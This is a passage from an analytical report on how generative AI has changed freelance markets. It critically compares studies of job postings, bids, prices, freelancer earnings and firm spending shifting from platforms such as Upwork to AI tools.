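Clients also say what level of experience they want. In complementary work, postings open to novices fell by about 15 percent, while those for more experienced people barely changed. AI may already have been able to do the simplest coding jobs. Teutloff and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that inexperienced employees became more productive with AI and no longer needed help from inexperienced freelancers. If so, the missing postings measure what AI could do with an employee using it, rather than on its own.

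### New work building things with AI

Postings for AI-powered chatbots rose by 179 percent relative to unaffected work, and those for machine learning by 24 percent. Teutloff and colleagues had labeled both groups complementary, but the rise in chatbot postings probably came less from language models speeding up developers' work than from businesses that had just seen ChatGPT and wanted something like it on their own websites. The Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, a press summary of the study, attributes part of the growth to hype.

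Growth of this kind shows that clients want to use AI, but not whether it works. It also started from a small base. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, clients asked for ChatGPT skills in only 903 postings, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

By 2026 AI work had spread well beyond chatbots. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* reports that demand for AI video generation and editing rose 329 percent year over year, and it describes AI work as increasingly done with AI tools within existing fields. This makes postings harder to interpret, because a client who hires someone to make a video with AI has found the technology good enough to use but still needs a person to use it well.

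### More bidders for each job

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied both client demand and how freelancers responded, using 1.6 million jobs posted on an unnamed leading platform between September 2021 and August 2023. They excluded jobs with image-related tags and sorted the rest into 1,082 *submarkets*, or clusters of jobs needing similar skills.

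To predict which submarkets AI would affect, the researchers matched every skill tag to the most similar of 774 occupations with a published exposure score, and averaged the scores within each submarket. They then split the submarkets at the median score of the matched occupations, which put 917 in the exposed group and left about 165 for comparison. Moving this cutoff slightly did not change the findings much.

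After ChatGPT's release, job postings in the exposed submarkets fell by about 20 percent relative to the comparison submarkets, and total bids fell by about 15 percent. If 100 jobs had attracted 2,000 bids before, 80 jobs would attract about 1,700 afterwards, or about 21 bids per job instead of 20. Liu and colleagues found a larger rise, of about 15 percent, when they estimated bids per job directly. They added one to every figure before taking logarithms, which distorts the results for small submarkets and probably explains the difference.

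Demirci and colleagues also found that competition rose. For clients who posted jobs both before and after ChatGPT, bids per job rose 8.6 percent in automation-prone work relative to the comparison groups. We can't tell from either study how much of the added competition came from AI making proposals easier to write.

The jobs those clients still posted had also changed a little. Their maximum budgets rose by 5.7 percent, or about $13 on an average of $222, and the number of skill tags rose by about 2 percent, or one extra tag for every ten jobs. In the version published in *Management Science*, Demirci and colleagues describe the remaining jobs as more complex and better paid. A count of skill tags is a crude measure of complexity, and the change is tiny, but one would expect an increase if clients had kept the simplest jobs for ChatGPT. The average job would then get harder because the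 easy ones had disappeared, even if no single job changed, which is known as a composition effect.

Liu and colleagues found that programming postings fell about as much as postings in other exposed submarkets, but bids fell less because freelancers from other fields had started applying. They followed 132,260 freelancers who had bid both before and after ChatGPT's release, a group that was less than 7 percent of all bidders but made about 60 percent of the bids. After the release, these freelancers moved toward jobs that involved more programming. Freelancers who had mostly worked in exposed fields moved more than others did. Those with better ratings and higher earnings per bid moved the most.

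Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT lowered the barrier to programming for people who had not specialized in it. If that is right, the bids contain evidence of AI capability that the postings don't, because AI can help a newcomer write code even if the client still needs to hire someone. But a bid shows only that a freelancer thinks a job is worth applying for. Programming jobs on the platform paid about $345 on average, compared with $239 for other work, so writers who were short of work had a reason to bid on them even if ChatGPT didn't help much.

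### Why the estimates differ

| | Demirci and colleagues | Teutloff and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2021 to July 2023 | January 2021 to September 2023 | September 2021 to August 2023 |
| Postings | 1.4 million | Over 3 million | 1.6 million |
| Groups of jobs | 8 in the main analysis | 116 | 1,082 |
| Exposed work | Writing, software, engineering | 12 groups, mostly writing and translation | 917 submarkets with higher exposure scores |
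| Comparison work | Data entry, audio, video | 45 groups, including graphic design | About 165 submarkets with lower scores |
| Relative fall in postings | 21% | 24% | 20% |

Liu and colleagues report a fall of 22.1 percent, and Teutloff and colleagues report one of 25 percent. The figures in the table are slightly lower because a fall of 0.221 on a logarithmic scale is about 20 percent, and a fall of 0.28 is about 24 percent.

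The three headline figures are similar, but the findings behind them differ more. Demirci and colleagues' 21 percent is an average of a large fall in writing jobs and a small one in engineering jobs. Teutloff and colleagues' 24 percent covers almost only writing and translation, so it is best compared with the 30 percent that Demirci and colleagues found for writing. Part of the remaining gap may come from the comparison group. Teutloff and colleagues treated graphic design as unaffected because the first ChatGPT couldn't generate images, but image generators were already available. If those tools were also reducing design work on the platform they studied, some of the comparison group was losing jobs to AI, and 24 percent is an underestimate.

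The platforms may also have been growing at different rates. Every group in the ChatGPT analysis shrank on the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, while unaffected work grew on the one that Teutloff and colleagues studied. Henley Wing Chiu of the research website Bloomberry separately counted postings in Upwork's 12 most popular categories from just before ChatGPT to February 2024, according to Entrepreneur. Postings rose in every category except writing, translation and customer service. An evaluator who tracked raw counts on a single platform could have concluded that AI was replacing nearly everyone or hardly anyone, depending on the platform.

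The similar results from Demirci and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues may not independently confirm each other, because both teams quite possibly analyzed the same fall in postings on the same platform. Demirci's team counted 2,712 different skill tags and Liu's counted 2,719, over nearly the same two years.

This matters most for coding, where both of those teams found a clear fall. Teutloff and colleagues found no overall fall in complementary work, although the University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* lists JavaScript web design among the shrinking groups. Qiao and colleagues found that web developers gained jobs. The switching threshold model also makes a large fall in coding surprising. If AI caused all of the fall and clients judged the results correctly, chatbots were completing at least 21 of every 100 software jobs by mid-2023, for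 clients who mostly couldn't program. The equivalent figure for writing, 30 of every 100 jobs, is much easier to believe. Other changes in the software industry could explain part of the fall in coding.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which uses companies' spending records, points out that studies of job postings don't observe the firms that post them. In posting data, a client who switched to ChatGPT looks the same as one who ran out of money.

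### How close do these groups come to tasks?

The "software, app and web development" group is too broad to be of much use for measuring AI capability. It held 35 percent of the postings Demirci and colleagues studied, and could include anything from repairing a WordPress page to building a phone app. A moderate fall in its postings could mean that AI had learned to do the first but not the second, or that it had become slightly useful for both.

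Liu and colleagues sort jobs into the narrowest groups, but their main estimate combines the 917 exposed submarkets into one number. Results for individual submarkets would be hard to interpret anyway, because 1.6 million jobs spread over 1,082 submarkets and 24 months gives an average of at most about 60 jobs per submarket each month. Chance alone would typically move a count that small by about 13 percent.

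The 116 groups that Teutloff and colleagues used are a reasonable compromise, and writing "About Us" pages is close to a single task. The most striking changes are the extremes among 71 estimates, one for each group that AI might substitute or complement. Such extremes are usually partly due to chance, so a repeat of the study would probably find smaller ones. Published figures for the fall in "About Us" pages also differ slightly, with the Complexity Science Hub giving 50 percent instead of 59.

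A deeper limit is that all three studies sorted jobs by skill tags. Clients use a tag such as "copywriting" to show what sort of freelancer they want, and the same tag may appear on a job for one slogan or for a hundred product pages. The job's title and description would show the size of the job, but Teutloff and colleagues deliberately left these out when grouping jobs. So the studies support statements such as "by mid-2023, AI could write a good share of short marketing texts well enough for the people buying them", but they don't show how long those texts could be before the quality dropped, or which kinds of mistake clients would accept.

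### Jobs repairing AI's work

A client who tries AI and gets a poor result may hire someone to fix it, and the job posting can describe exactly what went wrong. Freelancer.com's listings for such work rose 87 percent between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760, according to *Guardian* figures cited in Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. Upwork reported a 70 percent yearly rise in similar jobs, and Fiverr said searches for "AI cleanup" had grown more than 20-fold since 2023. These figures aren't comparable because they count listings, jobs and searches, respectively, over different periods.

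Graphic design was the most common type of repair on Freelancer.com, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing. Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator who charges $65 an hour, turned down about $500 to repair 13 to 15 pictures for a children's book. The client expected each picture to take 15 minutes. The offer would have covered roughly half an hour per picture at his rate, so he presumably thought the work would take longer.

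These cases are useful because AI's failures rarely show up in ordinary postings. But repair work can increase even while AI improves. Suppose clients try AI on 100 jobs and half of the results need repair, which creates 50 repair jobs. If AI then improves so that only 30 percent need repair, but clients try it on 300 jobs, there will be 90 repair jobs. Some repair jobs exist only because AI has improved, since nobody pays to fix a draft that is easier to throw away. Search Engine Journal quotes McConnell telling one client that the work was beyond fixing.

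The count is also rough. Freelancer.com searched for phrases such as "correct AI" and "AI error", which would miss a client who only asks for better hands in an image and might include one who wants an AI system debugged. More clients may be using these phrases now that complaints about "AI slop" are common. The total is small, about 1 percent of the 1.1 million jobs that Freelancer.com's clients posted in fiscal 2024. The company also has a commercial interest in the story. Its press release *Humans Strike Back* had already linked growing demand for creative freelancers to "AI slop fatigue".

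Nobody records which model produced the faulty work, and for an evaluator this is the most serious gap. Matt Barrie, Freelancer.com's chief executive, said the jobs often come from small companies and entrepreneurs who use AI for a first pass. Some of them may use free or outdated tools, so a six-fingered hand in a 2026 posting may show a mistake that the best models stopped making some time ago.

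## What happened to freelancers' prices and earnings?

Writers and designers on Upwork earned less after the new AI tools appeared, mainly because they found less work. The evidence that any particular job became cheaper is much weaker, partly because "price" can mean several things on a freelance platform and studies measure different ones.

### Budgets, rates, agreed prices and earnings

Suppose a client posts a logo job with a budget of $100 to $200. A freelancer whose profile lists a rate of $25 an hour bids $120 and gets the job. She finds one other job that month, for $80, so she earns $200.

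The *posted budget* is what the client expects to pay before seeing any bids. It can respond quickly to the client's beliefs about AI, since the client can lower it without anyone's agreement. On Freelancer.com the budget also limits how low the price can go, because freelancers can't bid below its minimum even if they would accept less, according to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025).

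The *asked hourly rate* on a profile shows what the freelancer hopes to get. The *agreed price* is better evidence of what the work is worth because both sides have accepted it, but it is usually more than the work costs the freelancer to do. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) finds that this markup is significant even though the platforms have many more job seekers than jobs. Each freelancer still faces limited direct competition because searching takes clients time and freelancers aren't all alike. If AI made freelancers' work more alike, the markup could shrink and prices could fall, even if no client used AI instead of hiring.

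*Monthly earnings* depend on both the price of each job and the number of jobs. Galdin and Silbert note that most people on Freelancer.com treat the work as supplemental income, so their earnings there can drop to zero for reasons unrelated to demand.

Confusing freelancers' hourly earnings with the hourly rates clients post can be misleading. Upwork reports that freelancers doing AI work earn 34 percent more per hour than others. Chin and colleagues use posted rates on the same platform and find that they are 9 percent higher for AI-related jobs, but only about 1.5 percent higher after a statistical adjustment.

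### How an average can rise when no price does

Average prices can also change when the mix of jobs changes. Suppose clients post 100 jobs at $50 and 100 at $500, for an average of $275. If half of the $50 jobs disappear, the average for the remaining 150 jobs rises 27 percent to $350, even though no job's price has changed and total spending has fallen from $55,000 to $52,500.

This composition effect can hide a real price cut. If the price of the large jobs also dropped to $400, the average would be about $283, still higher than at the start. The median can be distorted even more, because it would jump from $275 (the midpoint between the two prices) to $500 if only the small jobs disappeared. Spending per client can rise in the same way when the smallest clients leave.

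According to The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs*, Xinrong Zhu, one of Demirci's colleagues, suspected that an effect like this caused the slight rise in budgets in their study.

One partial remedy is to compare jobs of similar size. GigRadar (2026), a company that sells software to people looking for work on Upwork, did this for fixed-price jobs under $500. The number of these jobs fell by 12.9 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, from 168,593 to 146,860, but the median price only fell from $74.90 to $74.62. The 25th and 75th percentiles barely changed either. If the cheapest jobs had disappeared fastest, all three figures should have risen, so the losses were probably spread fairly evenly across the price range.

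GigRadar concludes that AI is "deleting jobs, not discounting them." The data show that jobs disappeared, but without a comparison group they don't show that AI was the reason, and the difference between two neighboring quarters may be seasonal. The fixed $500 limit can also hide discounts, because a job that drops from $550 to $450 enters the under-$500 group near the top and raises the group's percentiles.

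### Fewer jobs and lower earnings on Upwork

Hui and colleagues followed 79,322 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023, keeping only those who worked in a single occupation. They used difference-in-differences to compare writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2.0 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent relative to the others.

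The 2 percent fall that Hui and colleagues found is probably an underestimate, and it is much smaller than the fall of 21 to 32 percent that Demirci and colleagues found in writing posts. Hui and colleagues measured jobs and earnings on an inverse hyperbolic sine scale, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is also defined at zero. For small numbers, a change on this scale isn't a percentage. The average freelancer started only 0.35 jobs a month, so a fall of 0.02 is about 6 percent. When the researchers used Poisson regression, a method designed for counts, they estimated that jobs fell by about 14 percent.

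Earnings dropped by more than twice as much as jobs on the same scale, but this doesn't show that prices fell. A freelancer who goes from one $500 job to none loses 0.9 points on the scale for jobs and 6.9 for earnings, so earnings can drop more than jobs on this scale even if every price stays the same.

Looking only at the months in which a freelancer found work gives a better test of whether prices changed. In those months, jobs fell by 4.7 percent and income by 5.1 percent, so income per job was almost unchanged. But the income estimate has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points either way, so prices could still have changed moderately.

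Hui and colleagues also compared freelancers with similar histories, and those estimates implied a fall of about 4 percent in income per job. When they compared writers with themselves a year earlier, the implied fall was about 25 percent. That figure is probably too large, because the researchers assigned all of a job's income to the month it began and collected the data in April 2023. A long contract that began in February 2022 therefore had 14 months to bring in money, while one that began in February 2023 had only two. This problem distorts the main comparison less because it affects both groups.

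The fall in total earnings is also less certain than the fall in jobs. Without adjustments for each freelancer's ratings, past income and past jobs, the fall in earnings was 3.5 percent and could have been due to chance. The adjustments are questionable because some of the "past" income was recorded after ChatGPT's release, and ChatGPT may have lowered it.

To study image generators, Hui and colleagues compared designers, image editors and artists with other freelancers, about 81,000 people in total. Jobs for the exposed group fell by 2.1 percent and earnings by 5.2 percent, almost the same as for writers. They find the similarity reassuring because the tools, workers and dates were all different. However, they measure the effect from April 2022, about three months before the date Demirci and colleagues use for the first public release of an image generator. Including months when few clients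 could use the tools would make the estimate too small. According to Brookings, losses for both writers and the image group were still growing when the data ended.

### A good record gave no protection

Hui and colleagues tested whether the best freelancers lost less to AI, using six measures: past jobs, past income, the skill level of earlier jobs, success rate, hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. None of them reliably softened the losses, and several were associated with larger ones. In the August 2023 version of the study, designers and artists with above-median past income lost a further 7 percent of their jobs and 14 percent of their income after the image generators appeared. For writers, the corresponding figures were about 1 and 3 percent, and the 3 percent could easily be due to chance.

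The later version uses the exact amount of past income instead of splitting people at the median. Its text says that a 1 percent rise in a writer's past income adds 0.5 percent to the loss of jobs, but the estimate implies that doubling past income adds about 0.35 percent. The difference between top freelancers and others is therefore smaller than that passage suggests.

Some of it may also come from the scale. If every freelancer lost a tenth of their jobs, one who went from ten jobs a month to nine would lose about 0.10 points, while one who used to get a job every other month would lose only about 0.04. The busier freelancer would seem to be hit harder, even though both had lost the same share of their work.

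If top freelancers did lose more, one explanation is that AI helped weaker ones catch up. Another is that top freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices significantly after the AI tools appeared. The switching threshold is lower when hiring costs more, so top freelancers' clients should have been the first to try AI, even if it often failed. Losses among expensive freelancers therefore don't show that AI had matched their quality.

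### Are freelancers becoming more interchangeable?

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, examine the catching-up explanation with a much longer record. They collected Upwork profiles in March 2026 and kept 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022. These freelancers completed about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. *Human capital* here means the skills, education, experience and reputation that make someone a better worker. If AI makes good and bad freelancers produce similar work, clients should care less about human capital and more about price.

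The researchers divided each freelancer's profile into four parts: *self-presentation* (title, description and skill tags), *credentials* (education, past employment and portfolio), *reputation* (past contracts, feedback and badges) and the hourly rate the freelancer asked for. A language model turned the text into lists of numbers, and a separate statistical model for each quarter used all four parts to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get.

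Siddiq and Zhang divided each prediction among the four parts using *Shapley values*, which average what each part adds over every order in which the parts could enter the model. Suppose there were only two parts, reputation and price, and the average freelancer had a demand score of 0.65. For one freelancer, the model predicts 0.85 from reputation alone, 0.75 from price alone and 0.90 from both. Reputation adds 0.20 if it enters first and 0.15 if it enters second, so its value is 0.175. Price adds 0.10 if it enters first and 0.05 if it enters second, so its value is 0.075. The two values add up to 0.25, the difference between this freelancer's predicted score and the average.

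The researchers then compared how these values changed in more and less exposed work. Translation, the most exposed, serves as one end of the scale and work with an exposure score of zero as the other:

| Change in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of human capital | −7.8% | −10.1% |
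| Contribution of asked hourly rate | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of expensive freelancers | −3.2% | −7.9% |

The second row shows that human capital added less to the predicted demand for freelancers in exposed work, which can happen even if clients choose among freelancers exactly as before. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* misdescribes this as a 7.8 percent fall in how important human capital was for predicting who got hired.

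Suppose clients need 10 percent fewer translations but judge translators in the same way. Because a single model covers the whole platform in each quarter, a profile mentioning translation would now predict less work. The contribution of self-presentation would fall for translators, even though a good profile would help them as much as ever when competing with one another. Credentials and reputation have the same problem because they include the titles of past jobs and contracts. Siddiq and Zhang's own check shows that self-presentation is related to a freelancer's field. The freelancer with the most similar self-presentation worked in the same broad category 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for random pairs.

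Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four contributions have to add up to roughly the fall in demand. They put more weight on the contribution of price rising while the others fell. But if cheap freelancers started doing better across the whole platform, the contribution of price would rise in any field with low rates, whether or not AI affected it. Also, price was already moving slightly differently in exposed work before ChatGPT.

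### Other explanations for the shift toward cheaper freelancers

The last two rows of the table are a more direct test. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles got more contracts than those with weak ones, and expensive freelancers got more than cheap ones. Both leads shrank more in exposed work than in less exposed work. But the scale Siddiq and Zhang used could account for much of the narrowing between strong and weak profiles. Like the scale behind Hui and colleagues' result about top freelancers, it makes an equal percentage loss look larger for busy freelancers.

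Work moved toward cheap freelancers, which helps to rule out one explanation for why price became a better predictor of hiring. If clients had stopped trusting profiles and taken a high price as a sign of quality, work should have moved toward expensive freelancers.

Another possibility is that AI-written profiles all sound good, so clients ignore them. Siddiq and Zhang reply that credentials lost value too, and a degree is harder to fake than a description. But the measured fall in the value of credentials partly reflects lower demand for whole fields, which weakens their argument.

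The researchers also can't rule out that the clients or the jobs changed. If AI had removed only the easiest jobs, experience should have become more valuable, which is the opposite of what they report. But a client who once hired an experienced translator might now hire a cheaper one to check an AI's draft. Work would then shift toward cheaper people because the job had changed, even if the two translators were no closer in ability than before. An evaluator could infer from this shift that AI can produce a usable draft, but not whether it helped weak translators catch up with strong ones.

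The statistical evidence for the two shrinking leads is also weaker than the sample of nearly 50,000 freelancers suggests, because only 102 types of work have exposure scores. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the scores among the types 2,000 times to see what chance could produce. For the final year, shuffled scores gave an effect at least as large as the real one 17 percent of the time for strong profiles and 12 percent for expensive freelancers. Both results appeared together in only 0.5 percent of the shuffles, so they are more convincing together than separately. But some of the scores are doubtful. Graphic design scores zero because the scores cover only language models, although image generators were available for most of the period.

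The study has each freelancer's asked rate only from March 2026, so it can't show whether prices fell. To check whether the 2026 rate could be used for earlier years, the researchers looked at the rates clients paid on hourly contracts. Asked rates differed a lot between freelancers, with a standard deviation of about $46, but the rates one freelancer received typically varied by only about $8 over time. That supports using the 2026 rate for earlier years. It also suggests that hourly rates change little even when AI changes a lot, at least among freelancers who stayed on the platform.

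### Freelancers who change what they bid on

Freelancers can respond to AI by applying for different jobs instead of changing their prices. *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024) studied this on a large platform. The May 2025 version reports that freelancers tended to switch fields or leave the platform when demand in their field fell, and to bid on lower-value jobs when the number of competing freelancers rose.

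Knowledge at Wharton reports that the project covered 312,143 freelancers. Those who had been active before ChatGPT's release submitted 51 to 62 percent fewer bids afterwards, although total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady. The drop in bids is hard to attribute to AI, since people selected for being active at one time will usually be less active later. In fields such as software and data analysis, the number of competitors rose, and established freelancers made a smaller share of their bids on jobs worth more than $1,000.

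The published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, reports that freelancers more exposed to AI moved toward higher-value contracts. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because one is about fields where competition increased and the other is about freelancers with different levels of exposure to AI. But they would have opposite effects on average bids. A copywriter who stops bidding on $100 articles and starts bidding on $400 marketing plans will seem to have raised her prices, even if rates for both kinds of work haven't changed.

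Moving to another field can also protect earnings. Liu and colleagues found that freelancers who moved into programming after ChatGPT kept their earnings, while those who stayed in affected fields lost about 21 percent. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of moving, since the freelancers who moved most already had better ratings. Still, because freelancers can change fields, steady earnings are poor evidence that AI can't do their old jobs.

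### Faster work and lower offers

The freelancers in Bangladesh whom Hasan interviewed said that clients use faster work as a reason to pay less. One designer said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes at most 15 minutes with AI. Another freelancer, who left graphic design for academic writing, said that "the easier the work became, the more the pricing came down." A third said that small tasks such as images and content ideas are now normally free. Clients also bring AI-generated ideas and expect the freelancer to redo them properly.

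A designer's hourly income can rise even when the price of a logo falls. A designer who spent 12 hours on a $60 logo made $5 an hour. If AI cuts the work to one hour and competition cuts the price to $15, she makes $15 an hour, three times as much. Whether she is better off then depends on how many logos she can sell.

These interviews are better evidence of how bargaining works than of how common it is. Hasan recruited participants through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups, and 25 of the 30 were students. He didn't interview any clients, so the accounts of their motives are secondhand. He suggests checking the pattern by following the price offered for the same type of task over time, which none of the larger studies here does directly.

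### Why volume is the better signal

Price is a noisier signal of AI capability than the number of job postings. If AI causes postings to fall, the drop gives at least a rough minimum for what AI can do, but prices may fall only because freelancers work faster or clients bargain harder.

Prices do have some advantages over job counts. If a platform loses a tenth of its clients in every field, postings fall but prices may not. Prices can also reveal pressure from AI that doesn't show up in job counts, such as when a freelancer offers a discount to stop a client from trying a chatbot.

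For a narrow enough task, price can even be a more precise measure than the number of jobs. Prices vary widely across GigRadar's jobs under $500, so chance alone would typically move the average price of 400 jobs by about 8 percent (using a geometric average, which limits the influence of the largest jobs), compared with about 5 percent for a count of 400 jobs. For a standard product whose price usually varies by 30 percent, such as a 500-word article on a familiar subject, chance would typically move the average price of 400 jobs by only 1.5 percent. An evaluator could then detect a smaller percentage change in price than in the job count, but would still need other evidence to tell whether AI had written the articles or only helped someone bargain.

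## Did the money and the tasks move from freelancers to AI tools?

In one large set of payment records, more than half of the businesses that hired freelancers online in 2022 had stopped by 2025. Over about the same period, AI went from nothing to nearly 3 percent of these businesses' spending. Establishing that AI did the freelancers' work is harder. Job postings alone can't do it because they don't show what clients did instead. Company payments, ChatGPT conversations and the wording of the postings each provide part of the missing evidence.

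### Following the payments

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Ryan Stevens studied the customers of his employer, Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses. The data show what each firm paid to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and to two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025.

The sample included only firms that spent at least $2,500 in each of two consecutive months of 2021 and paid a marketplace in each of the first two quarters of 2022. For his main estimates, Stevens also dropped firms that spent less than $2,500 in the final quarter, because a firm that had closed would otherwise have looked like one that had replaced its freelancers.

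The marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66 percent in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

The share of a firm's spending that goes to freelancers can fall even if the firm spends the same amount on them. If a firm spends $1,000 of its $100,000 budget on freelancers and the budget grows to $400,000, the same $1,000 drops from 1 percent to 0.25 percent. Stevens checked the dollar amounts and found that marketplace spending shrank, but only from about the third quarter of 2024. Until then, the share fell because the firms' other spending grew faster.

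To link the two kinds of spending, Stevens used a form of difference-in-differences in which the exposed group consists of firms instead of occupations. He sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. He reasoned that learning what AI can do takes resources at every firm, and that a firm with a large freelance bill has more to gain from it.

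By the third quarter of 2025, the most exposed group's marketplace share had fallen 15 percentage points relative to the least exposed group's. The most exposed group also started buying AI earlier, and its AI share rose 0.8 points more. This is the study's best evidence that AI replaced some freelance work, because a general slump in freelancing would not lead the heaviest users of freelancers to buy extra AI.

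But firms that hire freelancers online may be quicker to try new technology. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp's payment data to employment records for 21,559 American firms. The firms that adopted AI were larger, more technical and growing faster before they adopted it.

### Three cents or thirty cents?

Stevens then divided each group's rise in AI share by its fall in marketplace share. In the most exposed group, AI spending rose by $0.03 for every $1 that left the marketplaces, and in the next group it rose by $0.30. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* repeats this estimate and describes AI as "an order of magnitude cheaper."

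Multiplying each ratio by the fall in marketplace share gives the rise in AI share that it implies:

| | Most exposed group | Next group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fall in marketplace share | 15 points | 2 points |
| Extra AI spending per $1 lost | $0.03 | $0.30 |
| Implied rise in AI share | 0.45 points | 0.6 points |

The two groups increased their AI spending by similar amounts, so the ratios differ tenfold almost entirely because one group cut its freelance spending much more. This makes it hard to read the ratio as the cost of replacing a freelancer, since there is no clear reason for that cost to be ten times higher in one group. A simpler explanation is that firms bought roughly the same amount of AI regardless of how much they had been spending on freelancers, perhaps as subscriptions for their staff.

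The three-cent figure is also inexact. Dividing the 0.8-point rise that Stevens reports by 15 gives about five cents. He describes the savings as 20- to 25-fold, which means four or five cents, while three cents would be 33-fold. For the next group, the estimates were statistically significant only in the final quarter.

Both ratios leave out some AI spending. Stevens excluded Google, Microsoft and Meta because he could not separate their AI products from their other products. A firm that replaced an illustrator with Midjourney would show lower freelance spending and no AI spending. The ratios also count only how much more a group increased its AI share than the least exposed firms did. If the least exposed firms raised their AI share by 2 points and the most exposed firms by 2.8, the ratios count only the 0.8-point difference, even though the most exposed firms might have used all 2.8 points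 to replace freelancers.

The largest omission is probably staff time. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026), written with Ramp's lead economist Ara Kharazian, reports that businesses' AI use, like their card spending, holds steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends. The two economists infer that people still direct most of the work. The pattern is not conclusive, since an AI system that answers customers' emails would also be less busy at weekends. But if the economists are right, paid staff are writing the instructions and checking the results.

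The three cents covers the cost of the tool, *a* in the threshold model, but not the cost of checking, *t*. Suppose AI replaces a $120 freelance job at three cents on the dollar, or $3.60, and an employee who costs $40 an hour spends 40 minutes checking the output. The firm then spends about $30 in total, which is a quarter of the freelance price rather than the 3% it would be if only the tool were counted.

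### Would these firms have stopped anyway?

It is unclear how Stevens grouped the firms. He says he divided them into quartiles, which normally means four equal groups ranked from lowest to highest, but he also describes the top group as firms that put at least 75 percent of their spending into freelance marketplaces, and few businesses can have done that. The results fit quartiles better. More than half of all the firms that used freelance marketplaces had stopped by mid-2025. If half of a group that started above 75 percent had stopped, its average share would have fallen by at least 37 points, but the top group's share fell by only 15.

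Even under the ranking, the top group must have spent about 15 percent or more of its money on marketplaces, while the whole sample spent less than 1 percent. These are presumably small firms, for which a single website project could take up much of a quarter's spending.

That matters because Stevens chose the groups using one quarter. A firm whose freelance share swings between 5 and 25 percent and averages 15 is most likely to land in the top group in a quarter when its share is 25 percent. Its share will later tend to return to 15 percent, a 10-point fall unrelated to AI. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Requiring payments in two consecutive quarters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a project can easily last six months.

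The same doubt applies to the finding that over half the firms had stopped hiring freelancers. Firms also stop because they finish their websites or hire their own designer. If 40 percent of the businesses that hire freelancers in a given year normally stop within three years, AI could explain only a small part of what Stevens found. He has no earlier group of firms for comparison.

The most exposed firms spent significantly more on marketplaces in the last quarter of 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so their share was already falling before ChatGPT. Stevens acknowledges this but argues that the later drop was much larger and lasted. However, a steady decline would also look much larger after three years than after three months, and his data include only two quarters from before 2022.

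Stevens dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022 instead of November 30. That error alone doesn't affect the results, because both dates fall in the fourth quarter. However, the model's post-release period starts in July, at the beginning of the third quarter, so a firm that dropped its freelancers in August would be counted as reacting to ChatGPT before its release. This barely affects the estimates for 2025, but it makes the study a poor guide to the first months after the release.

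Some firms may have replaced freelancers with employees. Kharazian and colleagues found that the firms spending most on AI per employee had about 10 percent more staff over the two years after adoption than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. They describe the freelance study, which Stevens also wrote, as limited to one kind of spending. If a growing firm replaced its freelancers with its first staff writer and bought her a ChatGPT subscription, its payments data would look the same as if it had replaced them with ChatGPT.

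### The figures for early 2026

Moretti's Ramp newsletter *What the jobs report won't show* (2026) extends the data to the first quarter of 2026. By then, the marketplaces' share had fallen to 0.10 percent, AI's share had roughly doubled in six months to 5.98 percent, and 58.5 percent of the firms that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped using them. Moretti reports that substitution has accelerated.

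The marketplace share did fall faster, by about 15 percent a quarter compared with 10 percent before, but firms did not stop using freelancers any faster. By the second quarter of 2025, twelve quarters after the starting point, about 50.5 percent had stopped, which means that about 5.7 percent of the remaining users stopped each quarter. Over the next three quarters the proportion rose to 58.5 percent, which is also 5.7 percent a quarter. If a series of better models had been pushing firms to stop, that rate would probably have risen.

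AI spending has also grown far more than freelance spending has fallen. Since late 2021, the share of these firms' spending that goes to freelance marketplaces has fallen by 0.56 percentage points, while the share that goes to AI has risen by 5.98. Even if every lost freelance dollar had gone to AI, that would account for less than a tenth of the firms' AI spending. If firms spent thirty cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers, it would account for about 3 percent, and at three cents, about 0.3 percent. Nearly all the AI money pays for something else, such as helping employees or running AI features in the firms' own products.

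An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat a rise or fall in AI spending as a sign that AI has become better or worse at freelance work. Kharazian (2026) says in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that cheaper models are pushing spending down. If a new model does the same job at half the price, capability per dollar has doubled, but spending may fall.

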